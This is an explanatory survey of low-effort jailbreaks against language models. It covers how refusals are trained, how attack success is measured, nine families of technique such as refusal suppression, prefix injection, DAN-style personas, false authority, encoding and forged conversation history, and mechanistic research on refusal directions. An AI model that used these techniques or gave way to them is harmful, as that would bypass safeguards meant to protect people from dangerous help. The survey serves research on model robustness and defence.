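# Low-effort jailbreaks of language models: how simple tricks combine and why they still work

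## What a jailbreak is and what it gets past

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to carry out a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks began to spread on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and people still share them on forums and in code repositories. Many require no technical skill. The writer can order the model not to refuse, falsely claim to have permission, cast the model as a character in a story, or rewrite the request in a code that the model can read. Some of the refusals these prompts bypass are trivial, but others cover help with weapons or cyberattacks.

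### How a model comes to refuse

Developers make a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text while an automatic procedure adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. The resulting base model only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam. Developers then train the model to follow instructions in two ways. They show it instructions paired with good answers, and they have people rate its outputs and train it further to produce the kind those people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

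Safety training uses much the same tools to teach the model to refuse or redirect categories of request chosen by the developer. Many developers add adversarial training, in which they write their own attacks and train the model to resist them (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report). In practice, the stages after pretraining overlap.

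Safety training mostly leaves in place what the model learned before it. Some developers try to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining text, but Bengio and colleagues point out that the datasets are too large for anyone to be sure of catching it all, and that some dangerous abilities, such as coding, also have legitimate uses. A model that refuses may therefore still have the knowledge and skills to answer. Developers can also train a model to be helpful without training it to avoid harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used such a "helpful-only" model to write harmful examples for training a filter.

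A language model produces a refusal word by word, by the same process as any other answer. It has no gate like the password check in ordinary software, which keeps the code behind it from running until the password is right. Training made the words of a refusal likely after certain kinds of prompts, and a different prompt changes the likelihoods. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that because refusal is learned, later training or a change in prompting may disturb it.

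Studies of models' internals support this picture. *Localizing Safety Alignment* cites a 2024 study in which researchers found, in each model they examined, a single direction in the internal activity that strongly controls refusal. Erasing it suppressed refusals, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. Later researchers have disputed that a single direction fully explains refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) lists similar results, including a finding that as few as 5% of neurons account for over 90% of the causal effect on safety behaviour. These results suggest that refusal depends on a small part of the network, but the interventions all require access to the model's internals, so they do not prove that a prompt can have the same effect.

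### The definition, and two cases that strain it

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the definition of a jailbreak that most later work follows in some version. In that definition, a restricted behaviour is anything a developer has trained the model to avoid. Given a prompt P that asks for a restricted behaviour, a jailbreak attack submits a modified prompt P′ to draw out an on-topic answer to P.

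Suppose a developer has trained a cooking assistant never to give out a certain bakery's bread recipe. Prompt P asks for the recipe. Prompt P′ makes the same request inside a story, in a cipher, or with a list of phrases the assistant may not use. Wei and colleagues sort the responses into three classes. The attack fails if the assistant declines and succeeds if it gives the bread recipe. If it misreads the cipher and explains how to make pancakes, the outcome is unclear. They did not grade the answers for accuracy or quality.

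*SoK* (2026), short for "systematization of knowledge", is a survey of robustness to jailbreaks that puts the same idea in functional notation. A transformation T turns the original prompt P into P′ = T(P), the model M returns a response R = M(P′), and the attack succeeds if Judge(R, P) is true. The judge compares the response with P, not P′, because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition.

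P is a plain harmful request, with no modification. As a control, Wei and colleagues sent 32 such requests, all drawn from the developers' own safety tests. GPT-4 answered one of them (3%), and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none. This control is needed to attribute a modified prompt's success to the modification.

If a model answers P without any trick, there is no P′, so the answer is a gap in what the developer's safeguards cover rather than a jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 report from the research group FAR.AI, tested four flagship models for such gaps with 360 plain requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Each model received each request ten times, and a request counted as answered if any of the ten replies complied. Grok 4.5 answered 15 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered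 none.

A model may also answer an unmodified request because the request was never restricted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier evaluation, in which models had answered between 31% and 52% of the prompts unmodified. Many were innocuous, such as a question about how websites sell subscriptions. The researchers judged that one of the ten prompts in the political activities category clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

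Cases where a user lies about being authorised are harder to classify. Suppose someone with no connection to the bakery tells the assistant that he is the head baker and gets the recipe. If the developer trained the assistant to refuse everyone, this is a jailbreak, because the false claim is a modification that drew out a restricted answer. Timm and colleagues include appeals to false authority among their techniques. But if the developer trained the assistant to help people who say they are bakers, the assistant followed its training and the user deceived it. The weakness is then in the rule, which depends on a fact the model cannot check.

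The formula also cannot distinguish the liar from the real head baker, since both type the same P′. Defining a jailbreak as a prompt *built* to get past a refusal brings intention back in, but nobody can read intention from the text. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by choosing test requests carefully. For half of their test set, Timm and colleagues asked outside experts to check for requests that had little or no legitimate use as written, so that no claimed job would justify an answer. This worked less well for chemistry and explosives, where the experts partly disagreed about what was harmful.

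### Prompt injection and retraining

Jailbreaking overlaps with prompt injection, which is usually an attack through instructions hidden in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), defines jailbreaks by their goal and target, and injections by how they work. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to obtain content that the model would refuse. In an injection, an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or a user because the model fails to tell trusted instructions from untrusted input. The survey also counts direct injection, where the attacker types the text into the chat, as prompt injection.

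Neither prompt injection nor jailbreaking is a subset of the other. A user who makes a translation tool write computer code has injected a prompt but broken only the application's rules. Using role-play to jailbreak a bare model, with no application around it, overrides nobody's instructions.

The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are used loosely, which affects how one reads published figures. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) classes jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. Bengio and colleagues use "prompt injection" for inputs designed to circumvent a model's safeguards, which also includes jailbreaks.

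Retraining is easier to distinguish from a jailbreak because it changes the model itself, while a jailbreak changes only the input. Someone who has a model's weights can train it further until it stops refusing, or can erase the internal activity that refusal depends on. This is mainly a concern with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developer cannot recall or update copies that people have already downloaded.

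Studies differ on how much of the input an attacker can change. Wei and colleagues let the attacker send messages in a chat window, but not change the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the conversation) or the record of earlier turns. Timm and colleagues allow changes to both, including invented turns in which the model appears to have complied already. Their attacker uses the model through a programming interface, which is open to ordinary customers.

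### Refusals by the model and blocks around it

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can surround it with other programs, called safeguard layers. The system that Sharma and colleagues built at Anthropic uses two classifiers, which are language models trained to sort text into harmful and harmless. One screens the prompt, and the other checks the answer as it appears and can cut it off partway. The guarded system refused more than 95% of the jailbreak attempts that the team had held back from training, while the model without classifiers refused 14%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that checks the answer together with its prompt and adds detectors that use little compute to monitor the model's internal activity. People who run a downloaded model on their own machines can leave such layers out.

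To a user, a block by a layer outside the model may look much the same as a refusal by the model. Timm and colleagues distinguished the two by recording which plain requests the provider's interface rejected before the model generated anything. The interface rejected all plain requests to Claude Fable 5 in every domain, so those results don't show how the model itself would have answered. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rejected 97% or more in biology and none in cyber. Gemini still complied with none of the plain cyber requests, because its own training led it to refuse them.

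Strictly, a jailbreak defeats safety training, while an attack on a commercial product may also have to defeat the product's other layers of protection. Many writers call both jailbreaks. Occasionally an attack defeats neither. In the invitation-only bug-bounty programme that Sharma and colleagues ran, one apparent success came from a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens (words or word fragments) after the classifier had flagged the answer.

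### How researchers count success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests, or of attempts, on which a judge marks the jailbreak as successful. The judge may be a person or another model. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that the name misleads, because most published rates count requests and not individual attacks, and a study may allow many attacks on each request. If one try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then at least one of K tries succeeds with probability

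1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p at 1% and K at 392, the result is 98%. The 392 comes from a real comparison, in which researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their new method, which had 392 responses per request to choose from, and 31% for a rival that had one.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent the 160 prompts mentioned above, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They sent each prompt 50 times at a setting that makes the output more random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the earlier evaluation had scored 88%, with a different judge. Some of that 83% must reflect how mild many of the prompts were. Even so, a success rate means little without the number of tries. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten tries get through about half the time. By the formula, that is a chance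 of roughly 7% per try, if the tries are independent and every request is equally hard.

A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues worry about these most, because a novice attempting something dangerous needs many answers in a row and cannot tell which are wrong. Studies define success differently, so their counts of universal jailbreaks are not comparable. Sharma and colleagues set ten questions and asked for answers at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model, while Timm and colleagues required success on at least 75% of a domain's 72 requests.

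A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack is chosen or revised according to how the target responds. Timm and colleagues, who call adaptive attacks dynamic, count any attack that doesn't use the target's replies as static, even if it includes a follow-up message written beforehand or a prompt reworded by another model. They tested only static attacks because of cost, so their results are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Adaptation can be as simple as trying ready-made attacks until one succeeds. Wei and colleagues simulated an attacker who did this with 28 attacks and succeeded on all 32 of their requests against both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

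A low-effort jailbreak is one that takes little time, no special expertise and no access to the model's internals. Effort here means the effort of the person using it, so a prompt that took its inventor weeks is low-effort for someone who copies it from a forum, at least until the developer trains against that wording. The term excludes methods that compute their text from a model's weights, as well as most expert work against the strongest safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers needed 27 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's older classifiers, and that the only one found against a newer design took 100 hours. By contrast, Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker using their toolkit to combine known techniques at random would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for the weakest of the four flagship models they ranked.

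## The families of cheap technique

Low-effort jailbreaks use a fairly small set of techniques, most of which fall into nine families. The attacker's goal is the same in every family, but the attacker changes a different part of the exchange, such as the rules for the answer, the identity of a speaker, the written form of the request or the conversation around it. The cooking assistant that must never give out a certain bakery's bread recipe again serves as the example.

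### Orders about the answer

In refusal suppression, the user forbids the words or forms a model normally uses to refuse. For example, the user might openly ask for a harmful recipe, without claiming a special identity or permission, and add that the reply may not contain an apology, a warning or a statement that the assistant cannot help. Unlike an order to ignore earlier instructions, with which it is easily confused, refusal suppression can restrict the answer without mentioning the model's rules.

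Persuasion is also similar to forbidding refusals, but only persuasion gives the model a reason not to refuse. Damianakis and Psounis use this rule to separate the two in PIAtlas, their taxonomy of prompt injections. PIAtlas does not cover jailbreaks as such, but it includes techniques that began as jailbreaks and recur in injections, so many of its rules for separating techniques also apply to jailbreaks.

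Prefix injection is an instruction to begin the answer with words that make a refusal unlikely to follow, such as a cheerful announcement that the recipe comes next. Unlike refusal suppression, it bans nothing, though some prompts use both. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025), a taxonomy of jailbreaks, uses the term more broadly for text placed ahead of the prompt so that the model takes it for part of the conversation so far, and treats the dictated opening as a common variant. Damianakis and Psounis classify inventing what the assistant has already said as forgery and dictating what it says next as a constraint on the answer. Only the latter is prefix injection in the narrower sense.

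### Claims about who is speaking

With a persona, the user gives the model a new identity, such as by telling the cooking assistant to speak as a gossiping retired baker or as a different AI that has no rules. The user makes no claim about themselves and doesn't have to change the wording of the request for the recipe.

Personas are very common. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 participants from a master's course in Rome attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text, and labelled the 1,364 resulting dialogues by technique. Role-play was the most frequent technique in combined attacks, with 331 occurrences, 240 of which asked the model to play another AI. One course and one model are limited evidence about attackers in general, but the students were free to choose their techniques.

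False authority changes the user's apparent standing. The user says that he is the head baker, that the owner has approved the request, or that a famous chef considers it harmless. The model's own role as a cooking assistant stays the same. Personas also involve a role, but Damianakis and Psounis classify a role as a persona when it is assigned to the model and as an appeal to authority when a human claims it.

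An attacker can also fake authority through formatting, by making a sentence look like a message from the developer or the output of a tool. Damianakis and Psounis class these forgeries separately from claims of authority made in prose, because the forgeries misrepresent where the text came from, whereas a claim in prose offers a reason to comply.

### Stories and documents

Fictional and document framing make the request part of a piece of writing. To get a bread recipe, the user might ask for a scene in which a baker recites it to an apprentice, or supply a cookbook with an unfinished bread chapter. This changes the task the model appears to be doing, but it doesn't have to change the model's or the user's identity or hide any words.

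Timm and colleagues describe one document frame from their toolkit, in which the attacker presents an excerpt from an invented technical handbook with gaps in a later chapter. The surrounding chapters establish the subject and tone, and the harmful request is to fill in the gaps.

People easily confuse fictional framing with personas because stories often have characters, but a model can write a scene without playing anyone in it. Fictional framing also overlaps with false claims of purpose. A user who says he needs the recipe for a hygiene inspection makes a claim about the real world, which may be a lie, whereas asking for a story about an inspector involves no such claim. Damianakis and Psounis use this distinction to separate the two techniques. Giarrusso and colleagues instead group a pretence of academic research with role-play and fiction, reasoning that each places the request in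 a setting that seems less risky.

### Disguised requests

Encoding rewrites the request in another form that the model can still read. Common choices are Base64 (which writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols), simple letter-substitution ciphers and Morse code. Character-level disguise is a milder version, in which the attacker swaps letters for digits, puts spaces inside words, or uses lookalike letters from another alphabet. A person can often still read the result, but a filter that searches for particular words may miss it. Both methods change only how the request is written, without adding a reason to comply or a new setting, and its meaning survives if the model decodes it correctly.

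An attack that looks like encoding may be a plain-English question with a request for an encoded answer. Images of text are another borderline case. Timm and colleagues count turning text into an image as a disguise, like a cipher, while Damianakis and Psounis treat the image as a means of delivery and classify the words in it as if the attacker had typed them.

Translation puts the request into another language, often one with little training text. The meaning and setting stay the same, and unlike a cipher, the request needs no decoding instructions. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark for the filters that screen models' inputs and outputs, includes only under-represented languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It leaves out widely used languages, where safety training is dense, on the grounds that they are unlikely to challenge a filter. Asking the model to translate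 forbidden text is a different technique. For example, a user might paste in a forbidden sentence and ask for it in French, which looks like a harmless task.

### Changes to the conversation

An attacker can fake a conversation history in which the assistant has already complied with similar requests. For example, the history might show the assistant giving away the secret recipes of three bakeries, after which the attacker asks for a fourth bakery's recipe. The new request can be worded plainly because the attack relies on the false history. Many-shot jailbreaking uses a large number of these invented examples.

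Ordinary users also give models worked examples to show the format or style they want, which makes the boundary hard to see. In few-shot hacking, a technique from Waibl and colleagues, the examples are harmless questions with harmless answers, followed by the harmful request. The examples set up a pattern of helpful replies without inventing any misconduct. A user may also just claim in prose that the assistant gave him the recipe yesterday, which is closer to persuasion than to a forged record.

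Scripted follow-ups are messages that the attacker writes in advance and sends after the model's first answer, leaving the original prompt unchanged. One kind asks for more detail, whatever the answer was. Another uses the answer, for instance by asking the model to state its hesitation and then argue against it. Follow-ups resemble gradual escalation, in which a conversation starts innocently and each message goes a little further. But with a scripted follow-up, the attacker makes the harmful request in the opening prompt and uses the later message to try to get more from the model.

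### The four roles in an attack

The nine families describe what an attacker changes. Timm and colleagues instead sort techniques by the job each one does in a finished prompt, and they distinguish four roles:

- A core strategy carries the harmful request and can run as an attack by itself. The handbook with missing passages is an example.
- An augmentation adds pressure or context but does not contain the request. Personas set up in the system prompt, refusal suppression, false authority and invented examples all belong here.
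- A transformation changes the form of the content, as encoding and translation do.
- A follow-up comes after the model has answered the first prompt.

Their working set has 67 techniques, made up of 23 core strategies, 21 augmentations, 17 transformations and 6 follow-ups. They invented a few and took the rest from research papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. They rewrote most of the borrowed ones because they assumed developers had already patched the exact wording of popular prompts.

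The roles also work as a set of assembly rules. Each attack has one core strategy, any selection of augmentations, at most one transformation and, optionally, a follow-up. The limit of one transformation exists because a request that has passed through two tends to become unreadable to the model. If every selection were valid, the number of possible attacks would be

23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 ≈ 6.1 billion,

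where 18 stands for the 17 transformations or none, and 7 for the six follow-ups or none. Some techniques do not fit together, and Timm and colleagues put the number of valid combinations in the hundreds of millions. Nearly all of that variety comes from the augmentations, since each of the 21 can be present or absent independently.

A technique's role does not determine where in the input it goes. Timm and colleagues list several places an attacker can write to: the system prompt, the record of earlier turns, the user's message, the descriptions and results of software tools, and later turns. A persona, for example, would be an augmentation whether it was in the system prompt or the user's message.

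This division is convenient for building attacks because it shows which parts are interchangeable, but it explains less about why an attack works. For example, refusal suppression and a forged conversation are both augmentations, but they have nothing in common except that neither contains the request.

### Three other taxonomies

Giarrusso and colleagues sort jailbreak techniques into seven families by the mechanism that gets a prompt past the safeguards: impersonation and fiction, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. They combined earlier classifications and adjusted the result to fit the attacks they saw in the student exercise.

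Waibl and colleagues sort 13 techniques into three categories by how they generate the test prompts. Short programs produce most of the obfuscated prompts. For what they call cognitive and psychological hacking, a language model invents a scenario in one step and inserts the request in another. The last category, semantic and structural manipulation, places harmless questions from an existing stock around the harmful one.

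Damianakis and Psounis group techniques by which part of the text an attacker can change while keeping the request the same. Their six classes are instruction manipulation (the instruction itself), structural spoofing (its apparent source), obfuscation (its legibility), social engineering (the reason to comply), scenario framing (the situation) and output coercion (the form of the response). They divide these classes into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

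The table shows how each scheme classifies the nine families, with fictional and document framing on separate rows. Timm and colleagues do not assign a role to prefix injection, but it is an augmentation by their definitions because it carries no request.

| Family | Timm and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues | Waibl and colleagues | Damianakis and Psounis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | augmentation | goal conflict | no category | output coercion |
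| Prefix injection | augmentation | goal conflict | no category | output coercion |
| Persona | augmentation | impersonation and fiction | psychological hacking | scenario framing |
| False authority | augmentation | persuasion or privilege escalation | psychological hacking | social engineering; spoofing if done by layout |
| Fictional framing | core strategy | impersonation and fiction | psychological hacking | scenario framing |
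| Document framing | core strategy | goal conflict or obfuscation | obfuscation, if in a data format | several, depending on the document |
| Encoding | transformation | obfuscation | obfuscation | obfuscation |
| Translation | transformation | obfuscation | obfuscation | obfuscation |
| Invented compliance | augmentation | data poisoning | manipulation, with harmless examples only | spoofing, if the turns have speaker labels |
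| Scripted follow-up | follow-up | data poisoning, if it escalates | left out | classified turn by turn |

The schemes agree most on encoding and translation, where the change is visible in the text. They disagree most about invented compliance, because each classifies it by a different feature. Giarrusso and colleagues classify it by mechanism, which they take to be the corruption of the conversation's context, so they group forged examples with false facts and gradual escalation. They call this family data poisoning, a term that usually refers to tampering with training data, but these attacks don't change the model's weights. Damianakis and Psounis classify it by what the text imitates, which for a forged turn is the chat format.

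Two schemes can also group the same techniques for different reasons. *Guarding the Guardrails* puts refusal suppression and prefix injection together because both give the model a goal that competes with safety. By that standard, a request to summarise or polish a harmful text belongs with them too. PIAtlas groups refusal suppression with prefix injection because both constrain the answer, and it classifies the summarising task elsewhere, as a manipulation of the instruction.

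*BELLS-O* distinguishes some techniques by the position of the request. Few-shot hacking puts the harmful question last in a list of harmless ones, and distract and persuade puts it somewhere earlier. The scheme has gaps because Waibl and colleagues wanted to know whether a filter recognises an attack, not whether the attack works on a model, so they did not need to separate every ingredient. Their published sample of structural obfuscation, a request written as a policy file, includes an order not to refuse. The test data therefore includes refusal suppression under another name, and the results cannot show how well filters detect it by itself. A second dataset in the benchmark uses a finer division made by others, with 73 techniques that change how a request is framed and 75 that change how it is worded.

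Damianakis and Psounis tested whether six classes are enough by comparing them with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes. Of these categories, 779 fitted at least one class, and the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal or the route by which the text reaches the model. None required a seventh class. This is useful evidence, but the people who designed the classes also decided what fitted them. To check the labelling, a language model and the first author separately labelled 300 prompts. They agreed closely, scoring 0.97 out of 1 on the classes and 0.92 on the techniques. This shows that the written rules can produce consistent labels, but it doesn't test whether outside readers would apply them in the same way.

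### Prompts that fit several categories

"Do Anything Now", or DAN, is the best-known jailbreak persona. The user tells the model to act as an AI free of all restrictions. Many versions also set rules for the character's behavior or a fixed opening for its answers. Giarrusso and colleagues class DAN as a composite of fictional framing and goal conflict, which is slightly odd because their own definitions list playing an unfiltered AI under role-play rather than fiction.

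Damianakis and Psounis label DAN differently depending on whose description they are working from. For Wei and colleagues' description, they record a persona plus a required opening. For a 2026 taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons, they record a persona plus an order that overrides the model's rules. For a study of how practitioners attack models, they record only a persona. These labels are compatible because Damianakis and Psounis classify stretches of text, not whole prompts, and because people have rewritten DAN many times, so the name covers related prompts that don't all use the same techniques.

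If researchers give each prompt a single label, DAN counts as a persona and they credit any success to role-play, even though the set opening may have been the main cause. They can find out only by testing the prompt with one ingredient removed at a time.

A request for an unusual output format could be classified in two ways. If a user asks for the bread recipe in plain English but wants the answer in Base64, the request could be a disguise, since a filter that reads the answer may not recognise it, or an instruction, since the user is dictating the form of the reply. Damianakis and Psounis treat it as an instruction and reserve obfuscation for requests that are themselves hard to read, which lets them separate versions of the same trick. One of Wei and colleagues' Base64 attacks encoded the question and also asked for an encoded answer, so it receives both labels. A variant that asked only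 for an encoded answer is labelled only as an instruction. The distinction also matters in practice, because only a filter on outputs would have anything to decode in the variant.

Data formats on the input side are even harder to classify. An attacker can write the request as a configuration file or a policy document, full of tags and field names. Waibl and colleagues call this obfuscation because the structure hides the request. Damianakis and Psounis call it structural spoofing if the file is made to look like the system's own settings, and obfuscation if it only expresses the instruction as data or code. An attacker may well intend both, and a model may respond to either.

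The claim that a model is running in "developer mode" falls between personas and false authority. Giarrusso and colleagues count it as privilege escalation, along with claims to be an administrator and capital letters that imitate a command. Damianakis and Psounis divide these tricks into three categories. Claiming to be the developer is social engineering, because the claim is about the user. Saying that the model is in developer mode is scenario framing, because it changes the model's supposed situation. Capital letters only add emphasis, so they count as manipulation of the instruction.

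## Why instructions and claims of permission can override a refusal

Refusal suppression, prefix injection and false claims of permission all leave the request in plain words. The cooking assistant can see that the user wants the secret bread recipe, and it would refuse if he simply asked. Wei and colleagues attribute the effect of an added sentence or two to competing objectives, a conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to be safe. This explanation fits refusal suppression and prefix injection, which set rules about wording, better than it fits claims of permission, because a user who says he is the head baker may not create any conflict.

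### The argument, premise by premise

Wei and colleagues start from the fact that developers train one model for several goals: to predict text, to follow instructions and to avoid harm. Their argument about wording rules then runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers penalise a model for refusing harmless instructions, so it tends to follow them. A rule against apologising looks harmless by itself.
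2. Refusals usually begin in a few stock ways. A ban on certain words, or a dictated opening, can make those beginnings unlikely.
3. Once an answer has begun, the model tends to continue it, because in ordinary text people seldom start to help and then abruptly decline.
4. A user can therefore make a harmful answer likely without hiding the request or giving any reason to grant it.

On this view, the weakness comes from the training objectives, so making models larger would not remove it. Wei and colleagues cite InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 builds on. Its safety training also penalised drift from the base model and poor prediction of ordinary text, so some trade-off between safety and these other goals was unavoidable.

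"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) tested the argument on GPT-4 using only prompts, because the model's internals were not available. GPT-4 answered one of the 32 harmful requests (3%) when nothing was added. Refusal suppression, which adds rules against apologies and disclaimers, raised that to eight (25%). When the rules encouraged apologies and disclaimers instead, GPT-4 answered none. Prefix injection, which tells the model how to begin its reply, succeeded on 22% of requests with an eager opening but only 6% with a neutral greeting.

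These results fit the argument, but the numbers are small. Prefix injection worked on seven requests and its neutral version on two, a gap that could be due to chance. The inverted rules push the model towards refusing, so they are not a neutral control, and the 25% is better compared with the 3% without any attack. On Claude v1.3, by contrast, refusal suppression succeeded on 16% of requests and prefix injection on none.

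A ban on long words did about as well, succeeding on 22% of requests to GPT-4 and 25% to Claude. The ban rules out the formal vocabulary both models usually used to decline, without mentioning refusals. This suggests that wording matters in itself, although a list of odd rules might also work by distraction. In the same experiment, placing the request among unrelated instructions succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-4.

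### A worked example

Suppose that the cooking assistant, when a user asks for the secret recipe, starts with refusing words with probability 0.97 and with complying words with probability 0.03. The user adds a rule against the usual refusing words, and the rule cuts their weight fiftyfold, to 0.97 / 50 = 0.0194. The two weights now add up to 0.0494, and dividing by that total turns them back into probabilities:

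P(refusing opening) = 0.0194 / 0.0494 ≈ 0.39

P(complying opening) = 0.03 / 0.0494 ≈ 0.61

The rule gave the assistant no reason to comply. The complying openings gained probability only because their competitors lost it.

The result depends heavily on the initial probability of refusal. If that had been 0.999, the same fiftyfold cut would have left compliance at about 0.05. The result also depends on how many ways of refusing the rule covers. If 0.10 of the original 0.97 belongs to unusual refusals that the rule misses, such as a remark that this loaf stays in the family, the chance of a complying opening is only about 0.20.

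The user gets a recipe only if the assistant opens by complying and then carries on to the end, so the chance of success is the product of those two probabilities. If the chance of a complying opening is 0.61 and the assistant then carries on 95% of the time, the user succeeds with probability 0.61 × 0.95 ≈ 0.58. If the developer trains the assistant to stop after a bad start, so that it carries on only 5% of the time, the user's chance of success falls to 0.61 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03, even though the rule about wording still works as well as before on the opening.

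### Evidence about the opening of an answer

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to the shift in the example. It used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, mostly refused when the options were removed. With the options restored and no further instruction, the model gave a probability of about 0.5 to the word that begins nearly all its refusals. An instruction to reply with only a letter cut this to about 0.05, while just telling the model that the question was multiple-choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52. The effect held across three wordings of the instruction and also appeared in a second small model, Qwen3-8B.

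This supports the premise that a harmless-looking rule about the form of an answer can lead a model to comply instead of refusing. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks that produce long answers, because a single letter reveals much less than an explanation and the instruction changes the task as well as the wording.

The opening of a response matters so much because safety training may change little else. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with an apology and a statement that it could not help. It had learned from ordinary text that refusals usually continue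 as refusals. A developer can therefore make a model look safe just by making the first few words of a refusal likely.

Qi and colleagues tested whether developers' training had taken this shortcut by feeding harmful answers to both versions of each model, one token at a time, and measuring how much the two versions' predictions for the next token differed. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write example refusals do not begin with half a harmful answer, and reinforcement learning scores answers that the model itself produces, which rarely start with harmful content once it has learned to refuse. The model therefore gets little practice at stopping a harmful answer that has already begun.

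### Evidence that a begun answer continues

Researchers can separately test the premise that a model will continue an answer once it has begun by using prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the assistant's answer. The test then does not depend on the model following an instruction to write those words, but it requires access that many chat products do not give. When Qi and colleagues prefilled five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens in 57.0%. These results support the premise as a tendency, though the model often recovered even without special training.

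Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested whether such an opening defeats a safety mechanism or whether the model just continues it like any other text. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, a short agreeable opening cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. When Kwon blocked the early part of the answer from drawing on the planted words, harmful content fell from 51% to 18% of answers. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt left it at about 50%. In the base model, which had no safety training, blocking the planted words cut harmful content from 64% to 25%. Kwon concludes that most of the effect is ordinary continuation, with a small additional pull towards refusal in the safety-trained model.

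The opening of the answer must also commit the model to the harmful request. When Kwon began it with an equally agreeable phrase that introduced a poem, the model produced no harmful instructions.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, describe a competition between continuing the text and refusing the request. They studied a jailbreak that moves a cue to continue from inside the user's message to just after it, and looked for the attention heads (small components that pass information between positions in the text) that affected the outcome. They called heads safety heads if silencing them made the jailbreak succeed more often, and continuation heads if silencing them made it succeed less often. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the jailbreak succeeded on 16.0% of one set of requests. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five cut this to 4.4%,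 while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%.

This is the most direct internal evidence that continuing and refusing compete. It does not conflict with Kwon's result, since safety training could be competing against a general habit of continuing text. Deng and colleagues limited answers to 32 tokens, so they could not see whether a model would have reversed course later.

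### Refusal and the recognition of harm

The competing-objectives argument assumes that the model recognizes a request as harmful and answers anyway. If a jailbreak instead keeps the model from recognizing the harm, no objectives compete. Telling these cases apart requires measuring harm recognition and refusal separately, which early work on models' internals didn't do.

The earlier finding about a single refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who examined 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. A model's activity at a given layer is a long list of numbers, or vector. Arditi and colleagues averaged the activity for harmful instructions, subtracted the average for harmless ones and called the difference r. To stop a model refusing, they erased r from each activity vector x by removing the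 part that points along it:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x),

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. When they added r instead, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. They also found that adversarial suffixes, strings of text that a computer optimises to break a refusal, suppress the same direction. This at least shows that text in a prompt can act on it.

A single direction is still useful for controlling refusal, but later work shows that it poorly describes how models compute refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two corrections to the single-direction account, both from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request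 as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each, but shifting a model's activations along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

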